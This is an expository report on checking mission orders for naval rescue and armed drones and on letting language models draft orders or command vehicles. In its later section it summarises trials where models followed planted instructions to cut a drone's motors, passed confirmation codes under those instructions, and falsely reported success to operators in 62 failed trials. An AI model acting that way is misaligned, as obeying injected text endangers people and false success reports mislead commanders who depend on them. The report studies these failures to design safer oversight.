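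The published orders contain few such limits. The pirate order names no targets and sets no area or time limit for its attack, so nothing in it restricts the attack to the boats whose identities the commander confirmed. The hospital-ship order does set an area for its attack, but the area is a single point, and its coordinates have the same missing minus sign as the position in the sailor-overboard order.

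### What carries over to unarmed rescue

A rescue commander could use the same staged permissions as actions become harder to undo, giving separate permission to approach a swimmer, drop a raft nearby and tow the swimmer away. The lesson about evidence also applies, because a false distress signal could draw a drone away from a real casualty. An operator should want more than the signal before letting the drone leave.

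The defaults for rescue don't carry over to the use of force. When nobody answers or a permission expires, a rescue drone should usually keep helping, but an armed drone should hold its fire.

Carrying a weapon may make a drone worse at rescue. Survivors who can't tell whether it is armed may hide from it instead of waving, and a frightened crew may shoot at it.

When a drone does both jobs, the commander needs to set a lost-link preset for each goal rather than one for the whole vehicle. Suppose a member of the merchant crew falls overboard during the pirates' attack, and the link fails. The drone should stop using force but keep watching the person in the water. In the pirate order, an exception in almost any goal sends the drone home, which protects any fishermen nearby but means the drone stops watching the person in the water.

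## Checking the orders before launch

The published orders for the four missions contain goals that no branch leads to, an attack that nobody has to authorise, and two positions that are missing their minus signs. At least one of these faults remained after every path through the mission had been tested. An order can go through six checks before a commander relies on it, and each check is suited to finding different mistakes.

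| Check | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-formed file | A label that opens and never closes | The wrong task inside a goal |
| 2. Values in range | A latitude of 120 degrees | A longitude without its minus sign |
| 3. Logical consistency | Two different starting goals | An order with no constraints |
| 4. Rehearsal by a person | A branch that sends the drone home too early | A camera that misses people in rough water |
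| 5. Simulation | A search pattern too tight for the vehicle to turn in | Waves unlike those in the simulator |
| 6. Sea trial | A sonar that performs worse than its specification | Weather that didn't occur during the trial |

### The file and its values

Software does the first two checks almost instantly. A parser, the program that reads XML, rejects a file that breaks the format's basic rules. A schema, a separate file listing the permitted labels and values, allows a stricter check. Brutzman and colleagues use one for AVCL to confirm that each value has the right type, that the parts of the order are nested correctly, and that numbers are within allowed limits.

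A short example in the group's 2017 draft contains two slips, only one of which a schema could catch. The example labels a longitude "y", which any schema that requires the label "longitude" would reject. The text also describes a search at depths of 25 to 50 metres, but the code sets a maximum of 75. A schema would accept either maximum because both are plausible depths for a submarine. A vehicle that followed the code could hit the bottom in 60 metres of water.

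Software could partly fix this by generating the description from the code, so that nobody has to type it separately. The commander would then read "25 to 75 metres" and could object. But this works only if the commander knows which depth the mission needs.

### Four rules of the ontology

The third check covers the order as a whole. Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) software converts an AVCL file into three-part statements, such as "goal 1, next on success, goal 2". The converted file imports the Mission Execution Ontology (MEO) and its rules. A program called a reasoner then works out what follows from the statements and rules together and reports any contradiction.

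The group wrote the MEO in OWL, a web standard based on description logic, which is a restricted form of predicate logic. The restrictions ensure that a reasoner can always reach an answer, which the group couldn't count on with Prolog, but they also make some useful rules impossible to express.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Mission ⊑ ∀startsWith.Goal ⊓ =1 startsWith.Goal | A mission starts with exactly one goal and with nothing else |
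| M6 | performableBy(m, v) → ∀c (hasConstraint(m, c) → canIdentify(v, c)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can tell when any of the mission's constraints is at risk |
| M7 | performableBy(m, v) → ∀g (includes(m, g) → hasCapability(v, g)) | A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can carry out every goal |
| G7 | Goal(g) → ¬follows(g, g) | No goal follows itself |

M1 is in description logic, where ⊑ means that everything on its left also fits the description on its right, ∀ means "only", and ⊓ means "and". The table gives the other three in ordinary predicate logic, where → means "if, then", ∀ means "for every", and ¬ means "not". One goal can follow another indirectly. If goal 2 follows goal 1 and goal 3 follows goal 2, then goal 3 also follows goal 1, so G7 forbids loops of any length.

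Brutzman's 2020 list of the rules marks M6 and M7, which match an order to a particular vehicle, as impossible to express in description logic. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues had written in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (2017) that the MEO gives strong assurances that missions are "fully executable by specific target vehicles". Without working versions of M6 and M7, the reasoner can't provide that assurance, so a planner needs additional software.

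### An order that should fail M6

One constraint in the search-and-sample mission requires the vehicle to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. Suppose a planner gives the order to a submarine whose sonar reaches only 3,000 metres. A ship approaching at 20 knots would come within 1,000 metres just over three minutes after entering sonar range, instead of six and a half. The submarine can move about 390 metres in that time, half as far as it could with the required detection range.

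In the MEO, a vehicle can identify a constraint if it has a feature that can test that constraint. An engineer records that the submarine has the sonar and lists the constraints the sonar can test. The 5,000-metre constraint is not on the list, so the MEO does not show that the submarine can identify it, and under M6 the submarine should not get the mission.

A reasoner may build on a planner's mistake instead of flagging it. The group found that OWL can easily express M6 as an inference from the mission to the vehicle: if this vehicle can perform the mission, it can identify all the mission's constraints. So if the planner wrongly enters "this submarine can perform this mission", the reasoner adds as a fact that the submarine's sonar can detect ships at 5,000 metres.

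A query can find the gap. SPARQL is the standard language for searching such statements, and a suitable query could look like this:

```sparql
SELECT ?constraint
WHERE {
  :SearchAndSample meo:hasConstraint ?constraint .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    :Submarine1 meo:canIdentify ?constraint
  }
}
```

It requests every constraint on the mission for which there is no statement that the submarine can identify it. If the sonar's range is the only problem, the result has one row:

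| constraint |
|---|
| :Constraint5 |

The planner has to run this query before declaring the submarine suitable. After that declaration, the reasoner will have supplied the missing statement, so the query will return nothing.

In the group's early rules, a constraint on the mission applied to all its goals, but a constraint on one goal did not automatically count as a constraint on the mission. The group noted that it could add a rule to make it count. Without that rule, M6 could miss the limit on distance from shipping lanes, because that limit applies only to goals 1 to 4.

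The check also depends on the accuracy of the engineer's list. No rule in the MEO compares 3,000 with 5,000. If the manufacturer's brochure gives the sonar's range as 5,000 metres and the engineer believes it, the order passes, even if the sonar reaches that far only in calm water.

### When a missing statement is not an error

OWL makes an open-world assumption, so it does not treat a statement as false just because nobody has recorded it. This suits the web, where no database is complete, but it is a poor fit for mission orders because a commander wants to know about anything missing. Brutzman and colleagues reported in 2022 that rules they intended as limits sometimes led the reasoner to infer that unknown things exist.

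Suppose a writer forgets to specify a mission's starting goal. M1 requires one, so the reasoner infers that an unnamed starting goal exists and reports no fault, even though the vehicle can't start with an unnamed goal.

Two starting goals cause another problem, because OWL allows one thing to have two names. If an order starts with both "search area A" and "search area B", the reasoner can satisfy M1 by treating them as the same goal. It finds a contradiction only if someone has declared the two goals different, as the Naval Postgraduate School explains in its slides on the queries.

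By 2022 the group was exploring SHACL, a standard for checking whether data has a required structure. A SHACL check looks at the statements present in the data, so it can report when a required one is missing.

| Fault in the order | OWL reasoner | SHACL check with suitable rules |
|---|---|---|
| No starting goal | Infers an unnamed one | Reports the gap |
| Two starting goals, not declared different | Treats them as one goal | Reports two |
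| Two starting goals, declared different | Reports a contradiction | Reports two |
| A constraint the vehicle can't test | Usually reports nothing | Reports the missing ability |
| No constraints | Reports nothing | Reports nothing unless a rule requires one |

The last row shows a fault in the rules themselves. The MEO defines what may count as a constraint but doesn't require a mission to have any. An order whose only goal is "attack", with no ethical limits, is therefore a valid mission for any vehicle that can attack.

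Brutzman and colleagues point out that constraints can force a vehicle to consult a commander before it uses lethal force, but the published rules leave it to the writer to include one. It would be better if every goal containing an attack had to include a constraint requiring a person's authorisation. This rule would have caught the pirate order, where the authorisation appears only in descriptions, and the "warning shot" whose actual task is to attack. Requiring at least one constraint of any kind would be easy, but a writer could satisfy that rule with a limit on navigational accuracy.

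The same paper makes the much stronger claim that the MEO can show that no possible run of a mission breaks its constraints. This is true only of the mission as the MEO represents it. The paper acknowledges that the conditions for success, failure and an imminent breach lie outside the model, in text and diagrams that people have to write. For example, a reasoner has no data on a boat's speed or on when the boat should start braking to keep its distance from a swimmer.

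### Missions that have to repeat

The lifeboat drone tracks, stays close, reports, checks for relief and starts again. Each goal in that cycle eventually leads back to itself, so the order breaks G7. The pirate mission also returns to earlier decisions, and Brutzman and colleagues concluded from it that such loops are necessary. G7 made sense for missions that people wanted to test exhaustively, but it would rule out much of what a rescue vehicle has to do.

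OWL lets a designer forbid a goal from leading straight to itself, but it doesn't allow the same ban on a relation that carries through a chain of goals. The group therefore has to look for longer loops by other means. A query from the Naval Postgraduate School finds goals that follow themselves. In simplified form:

```sparql
SELECT ?loopingGoal
WHERE { ?loopingGoal meo:follows ?loopingGoal }
```

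An early version of the sailor-overboard order sent the drone back to goal 2 if it failed to get home. Restoring that branch to the corrected order should make the query return goals 2, 3, 4 and 5, because the drone can leave each of them and later come back to it.

That result depends on the reasoner, because the order records only each goal's immediate successors and the reasoner has to derive the longer chains. According to a note in the query file, someone still needs to configure the query software to use a reasoner and turn the reasoner on. Until then, an empty result may mean that the order has no loops or that the software checked only immediate successors. SPARQL has a notation for following a link any number of times, so a rewritten query could find loops without a reasoner.

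Because some loops are legitimate, finding one doesn't prove that the orders are wrong. The query will flag the lifeboat's tracking cycle just as it flags a mistake. The group allows a loop if it has a stopping condition, and the same file includes a note about a future query to check for that condition.

To prove that a loop ends, a tester needs some quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. The number of attempts left is the simplest. The time left also works if each pass takes at least a set minimum. For example, a mission with a 10-hour limit and at least 20 minutes per pass can repeat the loop no more than 30 times. Without a minimum, a fault that made every goal fail immediately could make the vehicle repeat the loop thousands of times before reaching the limit.

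Several of the stopping conditions that Brutzman and colleagues list can't support such a proof. Damage may never occur, and an operator's order may never arrive. Another condition is that further searching would bring little benefit, but a vehicle that keeps detecting false targets might never calculate that it has reached that point. These conditions are useful, but the mission order also needs a deadline or a count.

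Proving that a rescue mission will end also proves that the vehicle will eventually stop helping. A commander should check what happens when the vehicle stops as carefully as whether it will stop.

### Rehearsal and simulation

People can rehearse an order as soon as it passes the earlier checks, and a query can make this easier. The Naval Postgraduate School has a query that lists each goal with its description, its phase and the next goal after every outcome. In the sailor-overboard order, the row for "Track sailor until safe" gives goal 5, "Proceed to recovery", after all three outcomes. No rule in the MEO forbids this, but someone who knows how a rescue works could see from the row that the drone leaves whether or not the sailor is safe. The school also ran the query on the lifeboat mission and keeps the results with the converted order.

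Running the same order in different programs tests the software that executes it. The group ran the search-and-sample mission in Prolog and again, using a separate Python version, in COMBATXXI, a combat simulation used by the US Army and Marine Corps. The two versions agreed on both runs the group compared, one in which every goal met an exception and one in which every goal succeeded. Agreement makes a programming error less likely, but it wouldn't reveal a badly chosen branch, because both programs would follow it.

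The group's simulator, AUV Workbench, adds the vehicle's movement to these checks by modelling how water acts on the vehicle as it moves and turns in any direction. The group developed it partly because its second submarine, Aries, lacked the sideways thrusters that had let Phoenix manoeuvre in a test tank. Planners can use the simulator to rehearse a mission, follow one in real time or replay a recording.

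In 2020 the simulator could not yet run orders in version 3 of AVCL, which the group used to write its four missions. Brutzman and colleagues planned to convert the missions to version 2 until the simulator was upgraded. This weakens the test, because a successful run shows only that the converted order works, and a fault in the conversion could hide a fault in the original. The conversion may also conflict with the group's requirement that nothing should change an order's meaning between approval and execution.

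The 2020 report includes pictures of all four missions laid out in the simulator, but lists showing them being carried out as a future improvement. According to the report, the project also raised the method's technology readiness level, a rating US agencies use for how close an invention is to practical use, but the report gives no number. The Naval Postgraduate School's project summary now cites simulation playback of several scenarios as its demonstration.

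### What has gone to sea

The group has real experience at sea, but with simpler missions than the ones it now proposes.

| Part of the method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missions derived from rules and facts | Phoenix, in a test tank and at sea |
| Branches for success and failure | Aries, in simulation and in Monterey Bay |
| A third branch for exceptions | Rehearsals by people, and simulation |
| Ethical constraints checked during a mission | Simulation only |
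| MEO rules and queries | Converted mission files |

Phoenix completed all its missions in the water, but this did not satisfy researchers who wanted proof. By the same standard, a few successful sea trials of ethical constraints would not be enough, and the group has not reported any.

The missing trials matter because a simulator gives the software the swimmer's exact position unless someone deliberately adds errors, whereas a boat at sea has to find the swimmer first.

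In a small first trial, a boat could search around a floating dummy while an observer independently measures the distance between them. The testers would then compare each exception in the boat's log with the observer's record, and count the times the boat came too close without logging an exception.

### The four qualification levels

The sequence in which Brutzman and colleagues would have vehicles qualify has four levels:

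| Level | The vehicle may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Lifesaving force, in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Lifesaving force at long distance | Search and rescue |
| 3. Advanced | Lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout | Defence against pirates |
| 4. Operational standard | Lifesaving or lethal force where an enemy interferes or deceives; a person confirms identities and authorises lethal force | Protecting a naval force |

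Each vehicle would have a "qualification card" of tests. Some would use the real hardware and software connected to a simulated sea. Others would try to provoke the vehicle into breaking its constraints. For a rescue drone, a tester might send a false report that the sailor is safe, or fly a helicopter towards it while cutting the link. People would review the logs, and the results would apply only to the version of the hardware and software tested.

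The proposal doesn't set a pass mark. If a vehicle completes 300 independent trials without breaking a constraint, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it breaks one in fewer than 1 per cent of such trials. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a breach. A navy could run that many in simulation but would struggle to do so at sea, and a software update might mean starting again. It makes sense to use sea trials to test whether the simulator is realistic, then run most of the trials in simulation.

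The levels also introduce lost contact too late. In the scheme behind them, intermediate missions are distant but have real-time communication, and only advanced missions involve possible loss of communication. Yet the group's example of an intermediate mission is the lifeboat, where contact is expected to be intermittent or lost. A vehicle could therefore qualify for distant rescues without being tested on what it does when it loses contact. Lost-link tests belong at level 2, and probably at level 1, since a radio can fail beside the ship.

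Deception appears only at level 4, although a false distress call could mislead an unarmed drone too.

### Model checkers and run-time monitors

Engineers outside the project use two other techniques that would fill some of these gaps. A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach and tests a property that someone has written down. For the sailor-overboard order, the property might be:

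always (heading for recovery → sailor reported safe)

If success in the tracking goal counts as the report, a model checker would find that the order breaks this property and print a route that shows how. In one such route, the drone launches, meets an exception on the way to the sailor and heads for recovery. A commander might accept that route, because a damaged drone may be no use to anyone. But the commander would have to make that decision, whereas the MEO's rules allow the branch without a warning.

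Some model checkers also handle probabilities. Suppose the launch works 98 per cent of the time. The drone then finds the sailor at the reported position 60 per cent of the time, and in another 35 per cent it has to search, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time. After finding the sailor, it has an 80 per cent chance of keeping them in view until help comes. The chance that the drone does its job is then 0.98 × (0.60 + 0.35 × 0.70) × 0.80, or about 66 per cent. Counting the possible runs can't give this figure, because it treats rare and common runs alike. The probabilities for each step have to come from trials.

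Model checking resembles the group's exhaustive testing, and an NPS order is small enough for it. Model checking becomes difficult when the model has to include the sea, other vessels and a neural network that interprets camera images. Newer mission software has the same problem. In the system that Thierauf described in 2025 for the deep-sea vehicle Sentry, for example, the symbolic part is far easier to check than the learned part.

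A run-time monitor is a small program that reads the vehicle's data and repeatedly tests a condition during the mission, rather than before launch. In some designs, if the vehicle breaches the condition or comes close, it switches from its complex software to a simple backup controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. The aviation industry has a published standard for this arrangement.

The NPS constraints are a form of run-time monitoring, which requires a way to detect an imminent breach, but the orders don't specify one. Suppose a boat travelling at 5 metres a second must stay 50 metres from any swimmer. If it takes a second to react and then slows by 0.5 metres a second every second, it travels 5 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking, so the monitor must act when the boat is still 80 metres from the swimmer.

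In 2022 Brutzman and colleagues compared their method with other approaches to robot ethics. They objected to software that learns from numerical rewards because a large reward for completing the mission could outweigh the penalty for causing harm. They were more positive about answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can represent conflicting ethical priorities, but worried that commanders might struggle to understand the result. This is less of a problem with a model checker, because the commander can keep the same readable order and only has to understand the properties being checked and any route that breaks them.

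A model checker and a monitor would work well together, because the checker could test the branches before launch and the monitor could track the distances afterwards. Neither could detect that somebody had typed a depth of 75 metres instead of 50 unless a person had recorded the correct depth elsewhere.

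## Using AI models to draft orders and make decisions on board

People made the mistakes in the published orders, from the missing minus signs to the "warning shot" that attacks. AI models could now write some of these orders and make some of the decisions aboard a vehicle. A language model works with text, so it can turn a spoken sentence into a mission order. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can answer questions about what a drone's camera shows. Engineers use these models in three ways, each affecting a different human decision.

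| Use | Human decision it affects | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the order | What the mission is for, and what the vehicle may not do | A valid order for the wrong mission, which a careful reader can catch before launch |
| Recognising people or hazards | Whether to stop searching a place, and where to send help | A false report sends help to an empty patch of sea; a missed person usually leaves no sign |
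| Choosing the next goal | Which task matters most now | The vehicle does something plausible that the commander would not have chosen |

### The case against AI in command

In 2018 the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) group objected to letting AI direct a mission because no operator can answer for a system that nobody can predict, and Brutzman and colleagues repeated the objection in 2020. They were concerned about systems that work out each action from general rules, as Phoenix did, and systems that recognise statistical patterns. A set of rules with one hidden conflict could justify any action, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Systems that recognise patterns may fail on cases unlike their training data. Within a single task, the group would let machine learning help to classify a vessel as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, but would not rely on it to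 follow the rules of engagement.

This was a judgement about the AI of its time. Researchers now let language models command real drones, and the US military is paying for software that turns speech into orders. Some specialists remain cautious. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's maritime research centre, write that language models should not yet execute missions. They would use the models to diagnose faults, explain a vehicle's data and compare possible changes of plan, and leave the final decision to the operator and validated planning tools. A model on board might also pick out the most useful information to send over a slow link.

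Their reason differs from the NPS group's. They are less concerned with formal proof than with models that give inconsistent answers and confuse causes with effects. These faults are a particular problem underwater, where reports arrive late and out of order. They argue from experience in sea trials and report no experiment of their own. They accept that later models might take a larger role.

### Turning speech into an order

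In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. An NPS mission order contains similar information. Donovan also wanted the human, as the "ethical decision maker", to understand at all times what the system is doing and why.

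The department said on 19 November that the programme had advanced, but it will not publish results until the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes researchers exploring a similar arrangement for teams of underwater vehicles.

At least two of the successful entries in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition included an OpenAI model. Sources in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm or in targeting. But translating commands is not fully separate from operating the swarm. If a commander says "follow that boat" and there are two boats, the translation determines which one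 the drones follow.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) measured how often software using GPT-5 correctly turned plain-language missions into control plans for physical systems with several components. The software produced a workable plan for 91.4 per cent of the missions, but only 87.9 per cent got a workable plan that did what the person had asked. About one workable plan in 26 was therefore wrong. These wrong plans are more dangerous than a failure to produce a plan, because a mission without a plan doesn't start.

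A faithful plan can still be physically impossible. Buchholz and Carlucho (2026), in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, note that language models can't determine how long a command should run or whether a boat will drift into an obstacle. In their design, the language model chooses the actions, and a separate model of the vehicle's physics calculates the timing. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026), the language model first checks whether the underwater vehicle can carry out the mission. The NPS group also wanted this check but couldn't express it in its ontology.

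### An order with two meanings

Suppose a commander says, "Two people off a dinghy, by the north buoy. Find them and stay with them until the boat gets there." A language model might draft the first goal like this, leaving out the coordinates:

```xml
<Goal id="Goal1" title="Search for two people near north buoy"
      nextOnSuccess="Goal2"
      nextOnFailure="Goal3"
      nextOnException="Goal3">
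  <Search datumType="area" requiredPD="0.8" singleTarget=""/>
  <Duration value="2400"/>
</Goal>
```

Goal 2 is to track whoever the drone has found, and goal 3 is to ask the operator for guidance while the drone keeps searching. The "singleTarget" entry is blank because the commander didn't say what to do if the two people have drifted apart. If it is "true", the drone stops searching when it finds one person and stays there; if "false", it leaves that person to look for the second. Software would accept either value, so if an AI model filled in a guess, the order would have no visible fault.

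Before approving the order, the operator therefore has to decide whether the drone should stay with one person if it finds them alone or keep looking for the other. A model shouldn't make this decision, because the choice depends on what the commander values as well as on the facts. The operator may also realise at this point that the ship should launch a second drone.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planning system for spacecraft, shows how to get a model to leave a blank instead of guessing. It instructs the model to preserve what the operator explicitly asked for and to leave anything unsupported unspecified. Software then checks the result and sends any errors back to the model. For a rescue order, the errors should go to the operator instead. A schema that accepts only "true" or "false" would reject a blank, and a model that received the error might fill in either value just to pass the check.

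The model will also have filled in details that the commander left out, such as how far from the buoy to search and whether "gets there" means that the boat is nearby or that both people are aboard. The operator should see a summary that marks these as assumptions and separates them from what the commander said. Fixed software should produce this summary from the finished order, because the language model could describe the mission it was supposed to write instead of the one it wrote. This helps only if operators read the draft critically, which is far from certain.

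### Recognising people and hazards

A vision-language model can look for things that nobody trained a special detector to find, such as an upturned dinghy. *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) used one to check a drone's pictures for victims, fire and other hazards in a field test with mannequins and smoke. The model's output for each scene was a yes or a no, which is easy to act on but doesn't distinguish a clear view of a person from a doubtful shape in the smoke.

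Rescuers also need to know how often the answers are wrong. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) gives, for each type of terrain, the chance of detecting a victim who is there and the chance of reporting one who isn't. The chance of a false report matters a great deal in a large search. Suppose one person is somewhere in 200 equal squares of sea, and the detector finds 90 per cent of people but raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of empty squares. It will raise about four false alarms, so any single report has only an 18 per cent chance of being right.

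An operator could sort these reports quickly from pictures, but drones can't always send them. The search drones in *GLIDE* (2025) run victim detection on board and send only short messages, because the link can't carry raw images. The operator therefore can't check a false report, and gets no message at all when the detector misses someone. It would be better to send a small cropped picture with each detection, and occasionally a picture of a square where the drone detected no one. Pictures of these supposedly empty squares would give people some chance of noticing that the detector is missing swimmers.

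A drone can also find the person and fail to report it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) tested ten models in simulation on approaching, tracking and searching for targets. An episode counted as a success only if the model got close enough and declared the task finished. When they got close enough, the smaller open models succeeded less than half the time, while the leading models succeeded more than three quarters of the time. Under the NPS sailor-overboard order, a drone that hovered above the sailor without declaring success would run out of time, count the search as a failure and fly home.

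The order fixes what the vehicle does after a task succeeds or fails, but the model's output determines which result is reported. This weakens the distinction between using AI for a task and letting it direct the mission.

### Letting a model choose the next goal

In *SkySearcher* (2026), a vision-language model running on a drone directs the search towards where the target seems most likely to be. During the real flight, a human pilot flew the drone to each viewpoint the software suggested, but no person took part in perception or planning. Although the pilot held the controls throughout, they had less say over the search than a commander who approves a search plan and then loses contact with the vehicle.

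Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) report the largest test of models in command in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. The language model reads a request in plain English and sends commands one at a time to a server, which checks each command before passing it to the drone. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, flew most of the trials. The tasks ranged from a short hover to a long survey, and nearly all the flights were simulated.

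| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All scored trials | 1,037 | 914 passed and 123 failed |
| Order to fly 50 kilometres, far outside the permitted zone | 110 | No drone left the zone; the model declined 48 times and the server blocked the other 62 |
| Request to hover for about ten seconds | 110 | 26 hovered for between 8 and 12 seconds |
| Long survey supervised by the model | 9 | 3 passed |
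| Real drones, with a safety pilot | 27 | 25 passed |

The most common error, which occurred in 20 trials, was that the model treated "command accepted" as "command completed" and sent the next command without checking that the drone had arrived. In 16 trials, the drone did not fly part of the route because of a fault in the server's mission software. In another 13, the model followed a planted instruction to do something destructive. One model cut the motors in all ten of its planted-instruction trials when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off, and in none when it was on.

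In 62 of the 123 failed trials, the model reported success to the operator, which is more worrying in a rescue than the failures themselves. In one trial, the vehicle should have been at the launch point, but the model reported the mission complete while giving a position 1,209 metres away. A commander who received such a report might send the rescue boat elsewhere. In 30 of the 62 cases, the model was repeating a false success message from the server. When the error was plain in the information the model received, it made no false claims. Better information would therefore prevent many of these reports, though not all.

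The models also timed actions poorly because they had no clock and no command for waiting. A hover lasted however long the model took to produce its next few messages. Ramos Silva and Burke's solution is to have ordinary software handle timing and record the mission's progress. When the server held the plan, a drone kept flying for four minutes after the program commanding it had disconnected, and it completed a 37.8-minute mission.

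A drone beyond the horizon can't reach a large model in a data centre, so it needs one small enough to run on board. Ramos Silva and Burke tested small models on a laptop. The two that completed the set of tests managed only the basic flight and the refusal to leave the permitted zone, and failed all six multi-step tasks. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), the best pairing of small models completed 40 per cent of its missions, and the errors included invalid commands, repeated commands and missed objects. A large vessel could carry a more powerful computer, and small models will probably improve, but results from the strongest models don't yet apply to a small drone that has lost its link.

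### Fixed missions and the unforeseen

Missions that combine drones and boats have typically followed fixed sequences, which work poorly for coordination over long periods, according to *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026). An AI model can change the plan when something unexpected happens. In *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025), Ud Din, Akram and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 to plan missions for a simulated boat and revise the plans in response to feedback from its controllers.

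Ramos Silva and Burke's trials also give evidence of this ability. On one type of autopilot, the models completed 46 of the 67 ordinary missions in which at least one command failed or was rejected, and on the other they completed 39 of 74. On one real flight, a shutdown failed and the model found its drone still armed and close to the ground. The drone rejected the take-off command, so the model used a different command to make it climb. Someone writing a fixed order would have had to foresee that situation and include a branch for it.

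The NPS group's own orders also support this argument. People tested the sailor-overboard mission exhaustively, but its orders still send the drone home whenever it loses sight of the sailor. A capable model that knew the mission's purpose would probably keep looking.

But adaptability has drawbacks when the task is already well understood. A plain script with no language model passed all eight of the missions it could run in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests. A fixed mission is also easier for other people, such as a helicopter crew, to plan around.

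The objection about responsibility is harder to assess. The NPS group compares vehicles to subordinate crews, and no captain has exhaustively tested how a lookout thinks. Captains rely on a lookout's training, qualifications and experience, so a model that passed enough realistic trials could arguably earn similar trust. But a lookout, unlike a model, can be held to account along with the captain. Ten drones with the same model may also all make the same mistake, whereas ten lookouts will make different ones. The model may also change after it qualifies. During Ramos Silva and Burke's study, one company withdrew a model, and they had to replace it with a preview version of another.

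The group's argument is therefore still strong against giving a model unlimited choice of what to do next, but much weaker against letting it choose from a short list the commander has approved.

### Choosing within fixed limits

Several projects combine a language model with a more rigid structure. In *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model interprets instructions for inspecting a ship's hull. A behaviour tree, a fixed diagram of tasks and conditions, is meant to carry them out, but that part was still in development. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested language models directing simulated drones with and without separate planning software. GLM succeeded in every trial with the planner and in 70 per cent without it. Grok succeeded in 70 per cent with the planner and in none without it. GPT succeeded every time without the planner,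 though under a looser definition of success, so how much models depend on the planner varies a good deal.

An NPS mission order could work in a similar way. It now gives one next goal for each outcome, but it could instead give a short list of permitted goals and a default. The model would propose a goal, and the Mission Execution Automaton would accept it only if it was on the list. If it wasn't, or if the model took too long, the vehicle would follow the default. For example, a drone that lost sight of the sailor might be allowed to search downwind, return to the last sighting or climb for a wider view. Going home would be on the list only if the boat's crew had reported the sailor safe or the operator had ordered the drone back.

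People can test such a mission exhaustively, even though they can't test the model that way. In the search-and-sample mission, each goal has three outcomes. If the model can skip to any later goal after each outcome, there are still 3 possible runs from goal 5 and 9 from goal 4. Goal 3 can now lead to either of those goals, which gives 3 × (9 + 3) = 36 runs. The same method gives 144 runs from goal 2 and 576 from goal 1, compared with 57 when the order fixes every branch. A computer can check 576 runs immediately. If all of them are acceptable, the commander can approve the mission without knowing which run the model will choose.

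The limits have to be outside the model's control. In Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, the boundary of the permitted zone held every time because the server enforced it independently. The confirmation step for dangerous commands was weaker. The server sent the model a code and a warning, and the model had to send the code back to confirm. This stopped accidental commands and forged codes, but some models that were following planted instructions returned the code and cut the motors. A human approval should therefore reach the vehicle by a route that the model can't use, such as a message signed with the commander's key.

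A list of permitted goals prevents forbidden actions but not poor choices. The drone that has lost the sailor could keep searching in the wrong direction until its battery ran out, and every step would be within its limits. If the best action isn't on the list, the model can only suggest it to the operator, and without a link to the operator the drone has to follow its default. The commander can extend the list to cover more emergencies, but has to be willing to answer for every action on it.

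## Whether operators can use the authority they have

An operator can still give the wrong answer even when the system protects human approvals from tampering. The operator may have watched an empty sea for three hours before the request arrives, may be busy with another drone, or may assume that the software is right. In each case, the order reserves the decision for someone in a poor position to make it. Researchers have studied all of these problems, but seldom in conditions close to those of a rescue.

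### Following the software's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves. It leads people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because they received no alert. In a rescue, an operator might send a boat to a floating fender that the detector flagged as a person, or leave behind a sailor the detector missed.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and were told that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer. Given AI advice, participants with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent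 of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people too ready to defer to it. But a changed answer isn't always a mistake, since about half of the advice was right. The participants may also have been sensible to take advice, because their own answers were little better than guesses. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, while tossing a coin would average 2.5.

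In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to people more like future drone operators. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that its testing was unfinished, while the public made almost no distinction. The estimates adjust for age, practice scores and background in AI, but not for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

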